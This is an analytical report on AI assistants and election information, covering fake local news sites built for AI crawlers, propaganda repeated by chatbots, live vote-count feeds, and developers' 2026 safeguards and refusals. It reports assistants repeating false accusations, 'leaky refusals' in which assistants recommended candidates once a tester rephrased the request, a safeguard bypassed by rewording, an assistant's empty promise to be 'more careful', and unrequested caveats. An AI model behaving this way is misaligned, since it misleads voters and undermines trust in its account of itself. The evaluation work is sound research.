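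The operator had made the sites easy for AI companies to use. The sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. Many articles were written as questions and answers, which chatbots tend to cite. Each site also listed its articles in a plain-text file called llms.txt, which most websites lack. Many real news organisations block AI crawlers because they take articles without sending back readers or revenue, and this leaves sites like the Beacon with less competition.

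Less than two weeks before Election Day, NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine 37 questions about the ten House races. ChatGPT cited at least one site from the network in 19 answers, including 17 that cited a site posing as local news. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and linked to the Beacon. NPR asked each question only once, and with so few questions, the true rate at which ChatGPT cites the network could plausibly be from about 35% to 67%. The problem may be worse in smaller races. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited a site from the network every time.

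Gemini cited none of the sites, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also absent from the first page of Google's search results and from its AI Overviews. Voters who used Google's products were therefore much less likely to encounter them, which suggests that a developer's choice of index and ranking can keep such material out. But Google's products were among those that repeated the accusation against Talarico, so a product that avoids one kind of bad source may still rely on another.

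An ordinary accuracy test might not detect this problem. Most of the network's articles linked to sources such as voting records and mainstream news reports, so an answer drawn from them could be correct in every detail. It would still be one-sided, and the voter would think a local newspaper had done the reporting. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) relays a similar complaint from two news researchers in Politico Magazine, who found that leading chatbots served partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

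### Propaganda sites, attacks and betting odds

State propagandists also publish large amounts of text that search tools can retrieve. The best-known example is the Pravda network, nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and spread Russian claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that the ten leading AI tools had repeated false claims from the network. A false story can appear on many of its sites. Decode39 describes one story about Ukrainian deaths that appeared on 11 sites. An assistant may count such copies as independent confirmation.

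Decode39 also reports that NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude in 2026 with 20 false claims from Russian and pro-Iranian sources. Claude cited Iranian state-affiliated media once, which hadn't happened in NewsGuard's earlier tests, though one case doesn't show a trend.

AI assistants had repeated false claims from Storm-1516 before the Talarico videos. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim Storm-1516 had invented. Six repeated it, according to The Decoder, and Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence.

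IFPG, the nonprofit that tested chatbots on voting logistics in October, also studied questions about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made. NPR reports that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sites in reply to these questions, including ones flagged by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason, because a query that repeats an accusation will closely match pages written to spread it, while a neutral profile of the candidate may not mention it.

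All the chatbots in IFPG's test also commonly cited the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi when voters asked who was winning and what the latest polls showed. A market price reflects bettors' estimate of a candidate's chance of winning, which can be very different from the share of voters who support the candidate, as estimated by a poll.

Suppose polls put a candidate at 52% in a two-way race, and the result typically differs from the polls by about three points (one standard deviation). The chance of winning is then:

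P(win) = Φ((52 − 50) / 3) ≈ 75%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that the result is above 50%. In a betting market consistent with the polls, the candidate's price would be about 75 cents on the dollar. A voter who mistook that price for a poll would think a close race was a landslide, and might not vote. Tim Chambers, whose consultancy ran the study for IFPG, added that people can manipulate betting markets. Moving the price would cost less in a market with little money in it, and could make a weak candidate seem to have momentum.

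### How often voters meet such answers

NewsGuard publishes widely quoted figures on how often chatbots repeat false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard asks only about false claims already in circulation, and some of its prompts are designed to make the chatbot misbehave, so these figures don't measure a voter's chance of reading something false.

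NewsGuard's test of voice assistants in February 2026 shows how much the type of prompt matters. For each of 20 false claims, the researchers asked a neutral question, asked a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and requested a radio script presenting it as fact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives these results:

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live |
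|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% |
| Request for a radio script | 50% | 45% |
| All prompts | 22% | 23% |

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard's own account, gives the figures for radio scripts the other way round, but both versions come to about half. A voter checking a claim will normally ask a neutral or leading question. For neutral questions, each assistant failed on one claim in 20. Most of the overall failure rate comes from requests that only a propagandist or a tester would make.

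Refusals also affect these figures, because a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat anything false. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, in which chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods without a disclaimer in 152 of 570 answers (27%) and refused to answer 144 times. Excluding refusals, the rate was 36%, close to the overall rate in August 2025. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different claims, but it suggests that assistants may mainly have become more willing to answer, rather than worse at judging claims.

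In NPR's August test, chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, called chatbots with web search a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues". The evidence supports his view for a false story that is several weeks old.

The summaries are the greater concern because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey which found that about 60% of Americans read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Nearly 10% get news from chatbots, according to MundoNow. The summaries, which did worst in NPR's test, therefore probably have the largest audience.

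Brandt argues that chatbots helped the accusation against Talarico reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. She doesn't say how many people asked chatbots about it, whereas the video had hundreds of thousands of views on X. Mother Jones judged that fact-checkers might have stopped the smear before it could damage his campaign. Brandt's point about credibility is stronger, because someone who asked an assistant about the accusation that morning had probably seen the video and wanted to know whether it was true, so the false answers reached people, however few, just as they were trying to check.

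Fake local news sites are probably a more common problem for ordinary voters than fabricated scandals. ChatGPT cited them in about half of its answers to plain questions about candidates, which contained no false claims and didn't involve breaking news. Betting markets also appeared in replies to questions that real voters had asked. An invented accusation can do far more damage to a candidate, but a voter has to ask about it in the short time before anyone debunks it. Google and Microsoft could work out from their records how many people did so on 21 October, but the replies AFP quotes from them don't include a figure.

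## Election results in 2024 and 2026

On election night, the correct answer to "who is winning?" can change every few minutes. An assistant also has to recognise whether it has found a partial count, a projection or a certified result. A partial count is the number of votes officials have reported so far. A projection, or race call, is a news organisation's judgement that no other candidate can overtake the leader. Election officials formally certify the final result days or weeks later. An assistant that presents a partial count as a result, or a projection as a certified result, misleads the voter even if every number is right.

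### How far a nearly complete count can move

With 99.02% of ballot boxes counted in the first round of Brazil's presidential election on 4 October 2026, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro had 47.21% of the valid votes and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had 44.95%, according to Veja's *O vexame das pesquisas para Presidência da República em 2026* (2026). La Prensa's *Lo que dejaron las elecciones de Brasil* gives 47.03% and 45.16%. If those are the final figures, the lead shrank from 2.26 points to 1.87 while officials counted the last 1% of the boxes. The arithmetic also shows how unusual those boxes were, assuming they were of average size:

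final share = 0.9902 × share at 99.02% + 0.0098 × share in the last boxes

This gives Lula about 66% in the last boxes and Bolsonaro about 29%. Late votes often come from different places than early ones, or arrive by a different method, so an assistant can't safely project a final result from a partial count.

The same partial count had already made a runoff mathematically certain, so Veja could report one while the percentages were still changing. Even if Bolsonaro had won every vote in the remaining boxes, he would have reached only 47.7%, short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff.

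The United States has no national office that publishes a running count, so news organisations assemble one from local reports. The Associated Press (AP) news agency collects and verifies results in every county, parish, city and town, according to Google, which shows AP's figures in its search results. AP also declares winners, sometimes long after the polls close. AP's *Countering misinformation, AI in US elections* notes that the agency called the 2020 presidential race at 11:26 am on the Saturday after the election. In 2024, AP called control of the House of Representatives more than a week after Election Day. Before that call, an assistant asked which party had won the House should have answered that AP had not yet declared a winner.

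### Refusals, referrals and live counts on 5 November 2024

*Perplexity bets big on AI search during the election* (Goldman, 2024) describes how several assistants answered election questions on election day. Fortune published the article at 4:31 pm Eastern time, before polls had closed in any state. It shows how the companies had set up their products for the night, but not whether any assistant named a winner too early. *Voter's Helper*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers two more products. The table combines the two accounts.

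| Product | Response to election questions | Live results feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Declined and suggested Google Search | None |
| ChatGPT Search | Referred users to AP, Reuters and election offices, but answered at least one reworded question | None |
| Copilot | Declined and referred users to other sources | None |
| Perplexity | Answered almost any election question | AP |
| You.com | Focused on vote tallies | Decision Desk HQ, an election data company |

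OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Search the week before. When Goldman asked it about recent polling results, it replied that it "might not have the latest updates" and recommended news agencies and election offices. But when she asked how polls were doing in the swing states, it gave an overview of that day's polling, citing only Business Insider for the specific figures. Whether the safeguard worked evidently depended on how the question was worded.

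On Election Day 2024 and the day after, about 2 million ChatGPT responses told people who asked for results to check sources such as AP and Reuters, according to OpenAI (2024). That was twice as many as had sent people to CanIVote.org in the month before the vote. The figure counts responses, not people, and OpenAI doesn't say how many questions about results ChatGPT answered without this advice or how many users followed it.

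Referring users to AP was a sensible choice for a product without a live count, because AP's figures were free to read and the assistant avoided repeating an hour-old total. Gemini's refusal was less helpful in tone, but a user who followed its suggestion and searched Google for the results could still find the count. MediaPost reports that Google has had an agreement with AP for live election data since 2020.

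Perplexity took the greater risk with an election page that combined AP's live data with voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit that later supplied ChatGPT. Goldman tried a variety of ZIP codes and found no errors for her own part of New Jersey, but *Voter's Helper* lists problems with how the page handled Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s withdrawal from the presidential race, candidate profiles and write-in candidates. Perplexity eventually fixed many of these problems.

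Perplexity's answers to other questions came from ordinary web search, and their sources were weaker. Perplexity suggested a question about the role of battleground states, and the first source in its answer was the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper. One poll in the answer had Kamala Harris ahead in Arizona by 49% to 45%, although most polls had her slightly behind. When Goldman questioned this, Perplexity cited the same newspaper again. It then replied that it would be "more careful" in choosing sources in future. One conversation doesn't retrain a model or change how a search tool ranks pages, so users had no reason to rely on that promise.

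A spokeswoman said that Perplexity aimed for at least seven or eight sources per election query to cross-check them. But a list of battleground states and their electoral votes cited only the Hindustan Times. The errors in this small test came from search, not the AP feed, although the feed had no vote counts yet.

Cen and colleagues kept asking models their questions for another week after the polls closed, so they may have the best record of what models answered in that period. But nobody appears to have used those answers to measure how soon the models with search reported the result.

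### Telling a model who won

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished training before the 2024 vote, so their training data could not include the winner. This gap was among the easiest for an assistant with search to fill, because almost every news site in the world had reported the result, but Claude had no web search of its own until 2025.

A developer can also write the result into the system prompt, the instructions that a product places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that Donald Trump defeated Harris and took office on 20 January 2025, and tells the model to mention this only when relevant.

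Anthropic doesn't explain why it added the note, but it was an easy precaution of a few dozen words. Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was January 2025, after the election, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of events thinned out well before then. Its training text could have included only a few weeks of news from after the vote, compared with years of text in which the contest was still open.

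The model reads the note as text before the user's question, much as it would read a page found by search, so no retraining is needed. But the model doesn't have to decide to search, write a query or choose between pages, and the developer can add the note within minutes of a race being called. A clear note will usually override outdated information from the model's training.

However, a note corrects only the facts it states, so one about the presidency doesn't give the model the results of Senate races or ballot measures. It may not correct related assumptions either, just as telling smaller models the year did little to change their verb tenses. A model with such a note could name the right president and, a few sentences later, describe the campaign as still under way.

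Anthropic's published prompts also don't apply to its API. A company that builds a voter guide on Claude has to write its own note about who the current president is or connect the model to a search tool. If it does neither, its guide may give the wrong president while Claude's own app gives the right one. Researchers who test the bare API are also testing the model without the note. The note itself needs updating because it will eventually be out of date.

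AI assistants can misstate election results even when they aren't missing information. Holyrood's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won the 2020 US* reports that Grok told a user on X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election," citing supposed vote spikes and problems with mail ballots. Officials had certified Joe Biden's victory years before xAI launched Grok in 2023, so a later cutoff or a live vote count would not have prevented the error.

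### How a data feed differs from a web search

In 2024, ChatGPT sent people to AP for vote counts. On 27 May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would itself show live AP counts in the United States and Brazil from the autumn, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). AP's press release, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026), says the agreement covers national and state races and local races in major American cities, and runs through the 2028 general election. Folha de Pernambuco's *Criadora do ChatGPT anuncia plano contra desinformação eleitoral* (2026) reported that the aim was to give users verified figures instead of the distorted or premature ones that circulate on social media.

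A web search returns pages written for people, so the model has to work out when each page was last updated, whether a percentage is a poll or a vote count, and whether a candidate described as leading has since won. A data feed returns a record for each race, typically containing the candidates, their votes, the estimated share of the vote counted, the time of the last update and, after a race call, the winner. The assistant requests the latest record when the user asks, so it doesn't depend on an old copy in a search index. If the record names no winner, the assistant can report that the race is still open.

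A Brazilian study shows how far search can lag behind official figures even when they change much more slowly than a vote count. VeroRank, a company that tracks how brands appear in search results and AI answers, put 25 to 31 questions and search terms about the election to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews every day from 8 to 23 September 2026. It compared 4,184 factual claims in the answers with the records of Brazil's electoral court, taking into account the time of each official notice. Estado de Minas' *Estudo inédito* (2026) reports the results:

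| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Which party a candidate belonged to | 98% correct |
| How many candidates were in the race | 64% correct, 34% outdated |
| Date of the first round | 10% wrong |

On 9 and 10 September, the court's official number of approved presidential tickets rose from nine to eleven in less than 16 hours. The three systems consulted and cited the court's website more than any other source, but preferring an official site did not keep the number current. VeroRank used the study to publicise its launch, so the results call for some caution. But the pattern matches States United's finding that lists of candidates were often incomplete while basic facts about voting were right.

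The risk of a wrong answer would have been greater on election night. The final polls by Datafolha, Quaest and AtlasIntel, published the day before, all had Lula ahead, but Bolsonaro finished first. An assistant that searched for who was winning and opened one of Saturday's articles would have named the wrong leader, citing a reputable source less than two days old.

Without a feed of election results, the answer also depends on journalists publishing something the assistant can find. Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found that Grok and Perplexity owed much of the quality of their answers to professional news media and public broadcasters. A feed also depends on journalism, since AP collects the votes, but the assistant doesn't need an article to get the figures.

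An assistant with a results feed can still make errors. ChatGPT has to recognise that a question is about results, and its 2024 safeguard missed some questions about polls. A race in a small town may fall outside the agreement with AP, in which case the assistant has to search the web. The model can also receive the right record and describe a lead as a victory. Because Google also uses AP's data, a voter who checks ChatGPT's count against Google's will usually be comparing two copies of the same data, which would match even if AP had made a mistake.

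### What is known about the counts of October and November 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of ChatGPT's live vote counts for Brazil's election or the US midterms of 3 November. It is unclear whether Brazilians could use the counts in the first round. OpenAI described the integration in its update of 20 October, sixteen days after that vote, but didn't say when it began. OpenAI also wrote that election officials remain the authority on certified results, but a voter would need the answer itself to distinguish live counts from certified results.

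The closest evidence for the United States comes from a Princeton University audit that began a week after the midterms. From 11 to 14 November, researchers had 167 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine ask ChatGPT a set of questions through their own accounts. They compared the answers with those from a similar audit before the vote. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that AP had become ChatGPT's main news source.

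That doesn't show that the vote counts were right, or even that ChatGPT used the feed to answer these questions. AP also publishes ordinary news articles, which a web search can find, and the researchers couldn't see how the integration worked. They asked about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news, but not about vote counts.

The audit shows that ChatGPT's sources changed sharply after the election. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The share of all answers citing Ballotpedia fell from 38% to 10%. It makes sense to drop information about polling places once the polls close, but ChatGPT needs a source for results for longer. If OpenAI had switched off the AP counts as quickly, users could have lost them while officials were still counting close races.

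ChatGPT also recommended candidates more often after the election. It named one in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%) when asked which candidate best matched a user's main concern, up from 2 of 576 before. The researchers had changed "should I vote for" to "should I have voted for", so the past tense, rather than the date, may have caused the increase. CITP Blog describes the results as preliminary.

A proper test of the live counts would have to run while officials were counting. Researchers could ask the assistant about the same races every ten minutes and compare each answer with AP's time-stamped records to measure how many minutes behind its totals were and how often it named a winner before AP did. Close races would be the most informative, because AP may leave them uncalled for days while other websites and social media users already claim a winner.

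## Developers' safeguards for the 2026 elections

OpenAI announced its live vote counts as part of a wider policy for the 2026 elections, and Anthropic and Google also published policies before the midterms. NPR reports that Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, published none, and that Meta's policy does not mention its assistant, Meta AI. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, gave wrong or outdated answers to a quarter of the voting questions in IFPG's October test. X has a policy on misleading election posts, but Prem and Kshirsagar could not tell whether it covers what Grok writes. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Perplexity's 2024 election page was no longer active by June.

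### What the three companies promised

Anthropic set out its plans in two posts, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) in April and *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) in October. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) gives more details of the October post. OpenAI published its policy in May and updated it on 20 October. Richardson (2026) described Google's plans in September in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, and Google also has a standing page on elections, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*.

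| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT's answers | Democracy Works data in Claude's answers, promised for late October | Data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments in AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini |
| Web search | ChatGPT can search, with no rate given | Claude searched on 92–95% of test questions | AI features use Google's search ranking, with no rate given |
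| Referral | Links to official sources in the answer | A banner linking to TurboVote | Links to official resources |
| What the company prohibits or limits | Mass campaign messaging, election interference, discouraging people from voting | Deceptive campaigns, voter fraud, misleading voting information | Misleading election images, with no rule for written answers |
| Published test results | None on accuracy | Search, misuse and political balance, but not accuracy | None |

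None of the three companies published how often its assistant answers questions about voting correctly, which is the figure a voter would most want. It is available only from outside tests.

The companies also share a supplier, Democracy Works, so a voter who checks one assistant against another may only be comparing copies of the same record, as with AP's vote counts.

### What Anthropic's search test measured

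Anthropic tested how often its models search the web, using more than 200 prompts about the midterms, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concluded that people who ask about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

The test may have been easier than real use. Anthropic published one prompt in three wordings, all of which include "2026". Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that such a cue made other models search more often, so Claude may search less often when someone asks, "Where do I vote?" Anthropic hasn't shown how many of its other prompts included the year.

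A 95% search rate is weak evidence of accuracy. In Kale's test, Sonnet 4.6 searched on 94% of questions and still got 30% of those wrong. In ISD's June test, 36% of the same model's English answers to ordinary questions were wrong, outdated or incomplete. If Claude skipped the search on 5% of ISD's questions, that would account for at most 5 of the 36 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because ISD used different questions and reached Claude through an API, but it suggests that Anthropic measured the part of the process that was already working well.

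Anthropic's other tests cover misuse and bias. One paired 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated attempts to run influence operations, their rates were 94% and 90%, respectively. The newer Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on political even-handedness. These tests don't measure whether answers are current, so a model could do well on all of them and still give a voter the deadline from the previous election.

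The outside reviews that Anthropic arranged don't fill this gap. According to Financial Express, two organisations found that Claude rarely refused requests but sometimes added unrequested caveats or opposing arguments. A third found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. ISD's work with Anthropic dealt with defences against misuse and was separate from its June test of accuracy.

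### Official data late in the campaign

Google had the new data from Democracy Works first. In *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), Democracy Works announced on 9 September that voters would find its information in Google Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and "soon" in Gemini. Anthropic said on 14 October that Claude would have the data later that month. OpenAI reported on 20 October that its own connection was live.

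By 20 October, registration had closed in states with deadlines about 30 days before the election. Democracy Works' data could still help people there with polling places, ID and returning a mail ballot, and it arrived before Election Day, the busiest day for election-related conversations. In late September, 0.51% of the 250,000 US conversations that Anthropic sampled from Claude's own site and app were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day.

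The late start makes it hard to judge whether the data helped. ISD ran its test in June, before any of the three companies had announced that the new data was available. IFPG found errors in about one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers in October, but the published figures don't separate answers from before and after the connection went live. IFPG's report came out on 26 October, so much of its evidence on Claude probably predates Claude's access to the data.

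The Princeton audit found that ChatGPT usually cited Democracy Works before the election when users asked for voting advice, which is some confirmation that it used the source. But CITP Blog describes these as questions about whom to vote for, given a concern such as the cost of childcare, and Democracy Works' data on deadlines and polling places can't answer them. The citations don't show whether ChatGPT gave users the right polling place.

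Claude's banner is a simpler safeguard because it doesn't depend on the answer being right. Bernard notes that Anthropic's sample banner also warns that Claude's information may be out of date. States United recommends that other companies adopt something similar, partly because a banner stays in place when the assistant's way of presenting answers changes. Anthropic didn't report in its April post how many people follow the banner's link.

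### Requests to choose a candidate

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly restrict deception and campaigning, and neither promises to refuse ordinary questions about an election. NPR's testers posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative and asked Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini for recommendations in New York's state races. All five initially declined, but when the testers added that they were in a hurry, every assistant except Gemini listed candidates to match the voter's politics. Tim Chambers, who ran the IFPG study, called these "leaky refusals".

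Such requests made up only about 0.01% of conversations in Anthropic's September sample, or around 25 conversations. They seem to be more common for obscure contests. After the election, Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. An assistant may also find few reliable pages about those contests.

### What refusals prevented and withheld in 2024

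For the 2024 elections, companies had refused election questions partly because their models were out of date. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's answers on elections. In August 2024, it extended the limits to AI Overviews, image generation in Gemini and several other products, explaining that users depended on it for reliable and up-to-date information about candidates, voting and results. Microsoft directed Copilot users to Bing. Anthropic directed US voters to TurboVote. Verdict's *Anthropic introduces election policies for AI chatbot Claude* quotes the company's explanation that its model was "not trained frequently enough" to provide real-time information about specific elections.

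These limits prevented errors like the false mail deadlines ChatGPT gave CBS News, but they also withheld a lot of information. In the Reuters Institute's test before the UK election, Gemini answered only 10 of 100 questions. ChatGPT got 78% of the same questions right and 8% wrong. If Gemini had been about as accurate, answering the other 90 would have produced about 70 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, with most of the rest partly correct.

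Google had good reason to expect a higher error rate, because an earlier Gemini model was wrong more than 60% of the time when it answered from memory in the January 2024 test by election officials. At that rate, 90 refusals would have prevented at least 54 wrong answers, although the officials used a stricter standard and harder questions.

Whether an assistant should answer or refer depends on its error rate and on how much harm an error does. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, b the benefit of a correct answer over a referral, and h the harm of a wrong answer compared with a referral. Answering is better on average when (1 − e) × b is greater than e × h, which means:

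e < b / (b + h)

If a wrong deadline does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should answer only if it is wrong less than one time in eleven, or about 9%. IFPG's October rate for errors that could mislead a voter was 5.9%, which is below that limit, but it is an average over seven products. Claude, which was wrong on a third of voting questions in the same test, would probably exceed the limit. The limit also changes with the question. Many people never follow a link, so a correct answer helps them more than a referral. But a wrong polling place on Election Day could do far more than ten times as much harm as a correct one does good.

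None of the three companies explains its move away from refusal in these terms. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies may feel more comfortable answering because they think they have found ways to keep the answers neutral. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count some refusals on political topics against a model when they measure bias. Penalizing refusals makes sense for a question about tax policy, but declining can be the most accurate response to a question about breaking news, as it would have been for the false accusation against James Talarico.

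### Google's bare links in February 2026

Google's AI Overviews were answering election questions again by September 2025, when States United collected 216 of their answers. On or around 2 February 2026, during the second round of the test, lists of web results replaced many of the written summaries. The summaries from 28 to 30 January had averaged 224.5 words, whereas each list was introduced by a single nine-word sentence: "Here are top web results for exploring this topic."

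The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, close to ChatGPT's 10.2, but the text identifying which link voters should trust disappeared. Before the change, written summaries mentioned the state's election site 55.6% of the time, and always did when the question was about the nearest polling place. After the change, the rate was zero for all questions.

The fall to zero overstates the loss, because the bare lists still contained an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government sites, depending on the Google account. States United scored the lists as zero because they had no text in which to recommend a site. A voter could still reach an official page, but had to recognise it among nine or ten results.

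The lists of links had one clear advantage, since they contained no written summary that could misstate a deadline. But States United had found no factual errors in the summaries, so in this test the change removed correct explanations. More than 40% of the summaries' candidate lists were incomplete, however, and for those questions a link to the official filings could have been an improvement.

States United asked Google AI why the format had changed. Google AI answered that the aims were to improve accuracy, reduce hallucinations, address publishers' concerns and make AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence, because a language model has no information about its developer's internal decisions unless its training text or a page it finds describes them. Without such a source, it produces a plausible explanation, much as several models had given wrong dates for their own training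 cutoffs. States United nevertheless treats the answer as Google's stated rationale and bases a recommendation about commercial incentives on it.

Google doesn't appear to have explained the February change publicly, and Richardson's September post does not mention it. Google's closest statement came in autumn 2025, after The Verge found that searches about whether Donald Trump had dementia produced no AI Overview and only ten links in AI Mode. dev.ua's *Google blocks AI reviews for Trump's 'dementia' queries* reports the company's response that not every query gets an answer from AI. So Google was already showing only links for at least one sensitive political subject.

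Google seems more likely to have withheld written summaries from election questions as a precaution before the primaries than to raise revenue. In States United's spot checks, questions on other subjects still got summaries on days when election questions got only links. A change meant to make money would presumably have started with product searches, or at least included them. Summaries for election questions returned on 10–12 and 19 February before disappearing again, so Google may still have been adjusting the system.

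The limits did not cover all of Google's products. In a quick test in June, Bernard found that ordinary Google Search showed no AI text for election questions, while Gemini and AI Mode answered them. He concluded that Google's old policy was still in force, but Google had shown AI summaries the previous autumn and in January, so the policy had lapsed in between. By October, AI Overviews were answering election questions again. IFPG's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven products, including AI Overviews. A voter who used Google throughout 2026 could have received a summary in January, a list of links in February and a summary again in October, without being told why.

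### A letter from two members of Congress

On 7 July 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the heads of the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Election Commission and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They asked the four agencies to coordinate against AI-related threats to the midterms, including by developing and deploying ways to monitor and reduce them (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They also asked the agencies to learn more from AI companies about the companies' safeguards, testing and methods for detecting bias and misinformation.

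Lawler and Gottheimer wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others that spring. They say the replies acknowledged "the limits of voluntary safeguards". Senator Mark Warner also wrote to technology companies in March, but Bernard describes his letter as mainly about deceptive content such as fake images.

The evidence in the July letter was old. It cites research done "following the 2024 election cycle" in which more than a third of answers were harmful or incomplete and 13% were biased. Those figures match the officials' test of January 2024, which took place ten months before that election and covered models released in 2023. States United's results from early 2026, which showed few false statements but many omissions, would have given the agencies more current evidence.

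The letter also lets the agencies decide what to monitor. Officials could check dates and polling places against state records with little dispute, but a federal agency that judged whether answers about candidates were neutral could itself be accused of partisanship. The letter does not ask companies to publish error rates, although doing so would let outsiders do the checking. CISA and the Justice Department could also have helped more directly by restoring the deleted pages that many of the chatbots' broken links pointed to.

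### VoteMate and its planned comparison

VoteMate, a nonprofit, offers an assistant built only for voters. According to Stanford Impact Labs, the assistant works alongside a voter's ballot and draws its answers from Democracy Works' data for that location, Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other sources its developers have checked. It therefore starts with the voter's address and list of contests, which a general assistant often lacks.

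The main evidence for the idea comes from an earlier AI voter guide that a Stanford team built on Ballotpedia's data. In 2024, the team ran a preregistered experiment in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either the guide or their preferred source of election information. Those who used the guide reported a greater intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who better fitted their policy preferences. They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

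However, users' ratings are poor evidence of accuracy. Someone who doesn't know that a candidate has withdrawn can't mark a guide down for listing them. The published summary gives no error rate for the guide, and people who say they intend to vote don't always do so.

The team now plans to compare VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer. This would test accuracy and refusal together, which the companies' own evaluations don't do. VoteMate's chief executive and Ballotpedia's director of technology operations are both on the team, so the choice of reference answers will matter. If the researchers check answers against Ballotpedia, VoteMate could score well by repeating its own source, even where its pages are out of date. State records and news reports from the day each question is asked would be a fairer standard.

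The researchers would also need to test the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the voting data their developers added in 2026. VoteMate's advantage on registration deadlines may be small now that general assistants use the same supplier. It should be larger on candidates for local office, where VoteMate has the voter's ballot and a general assistant may have only a web search.
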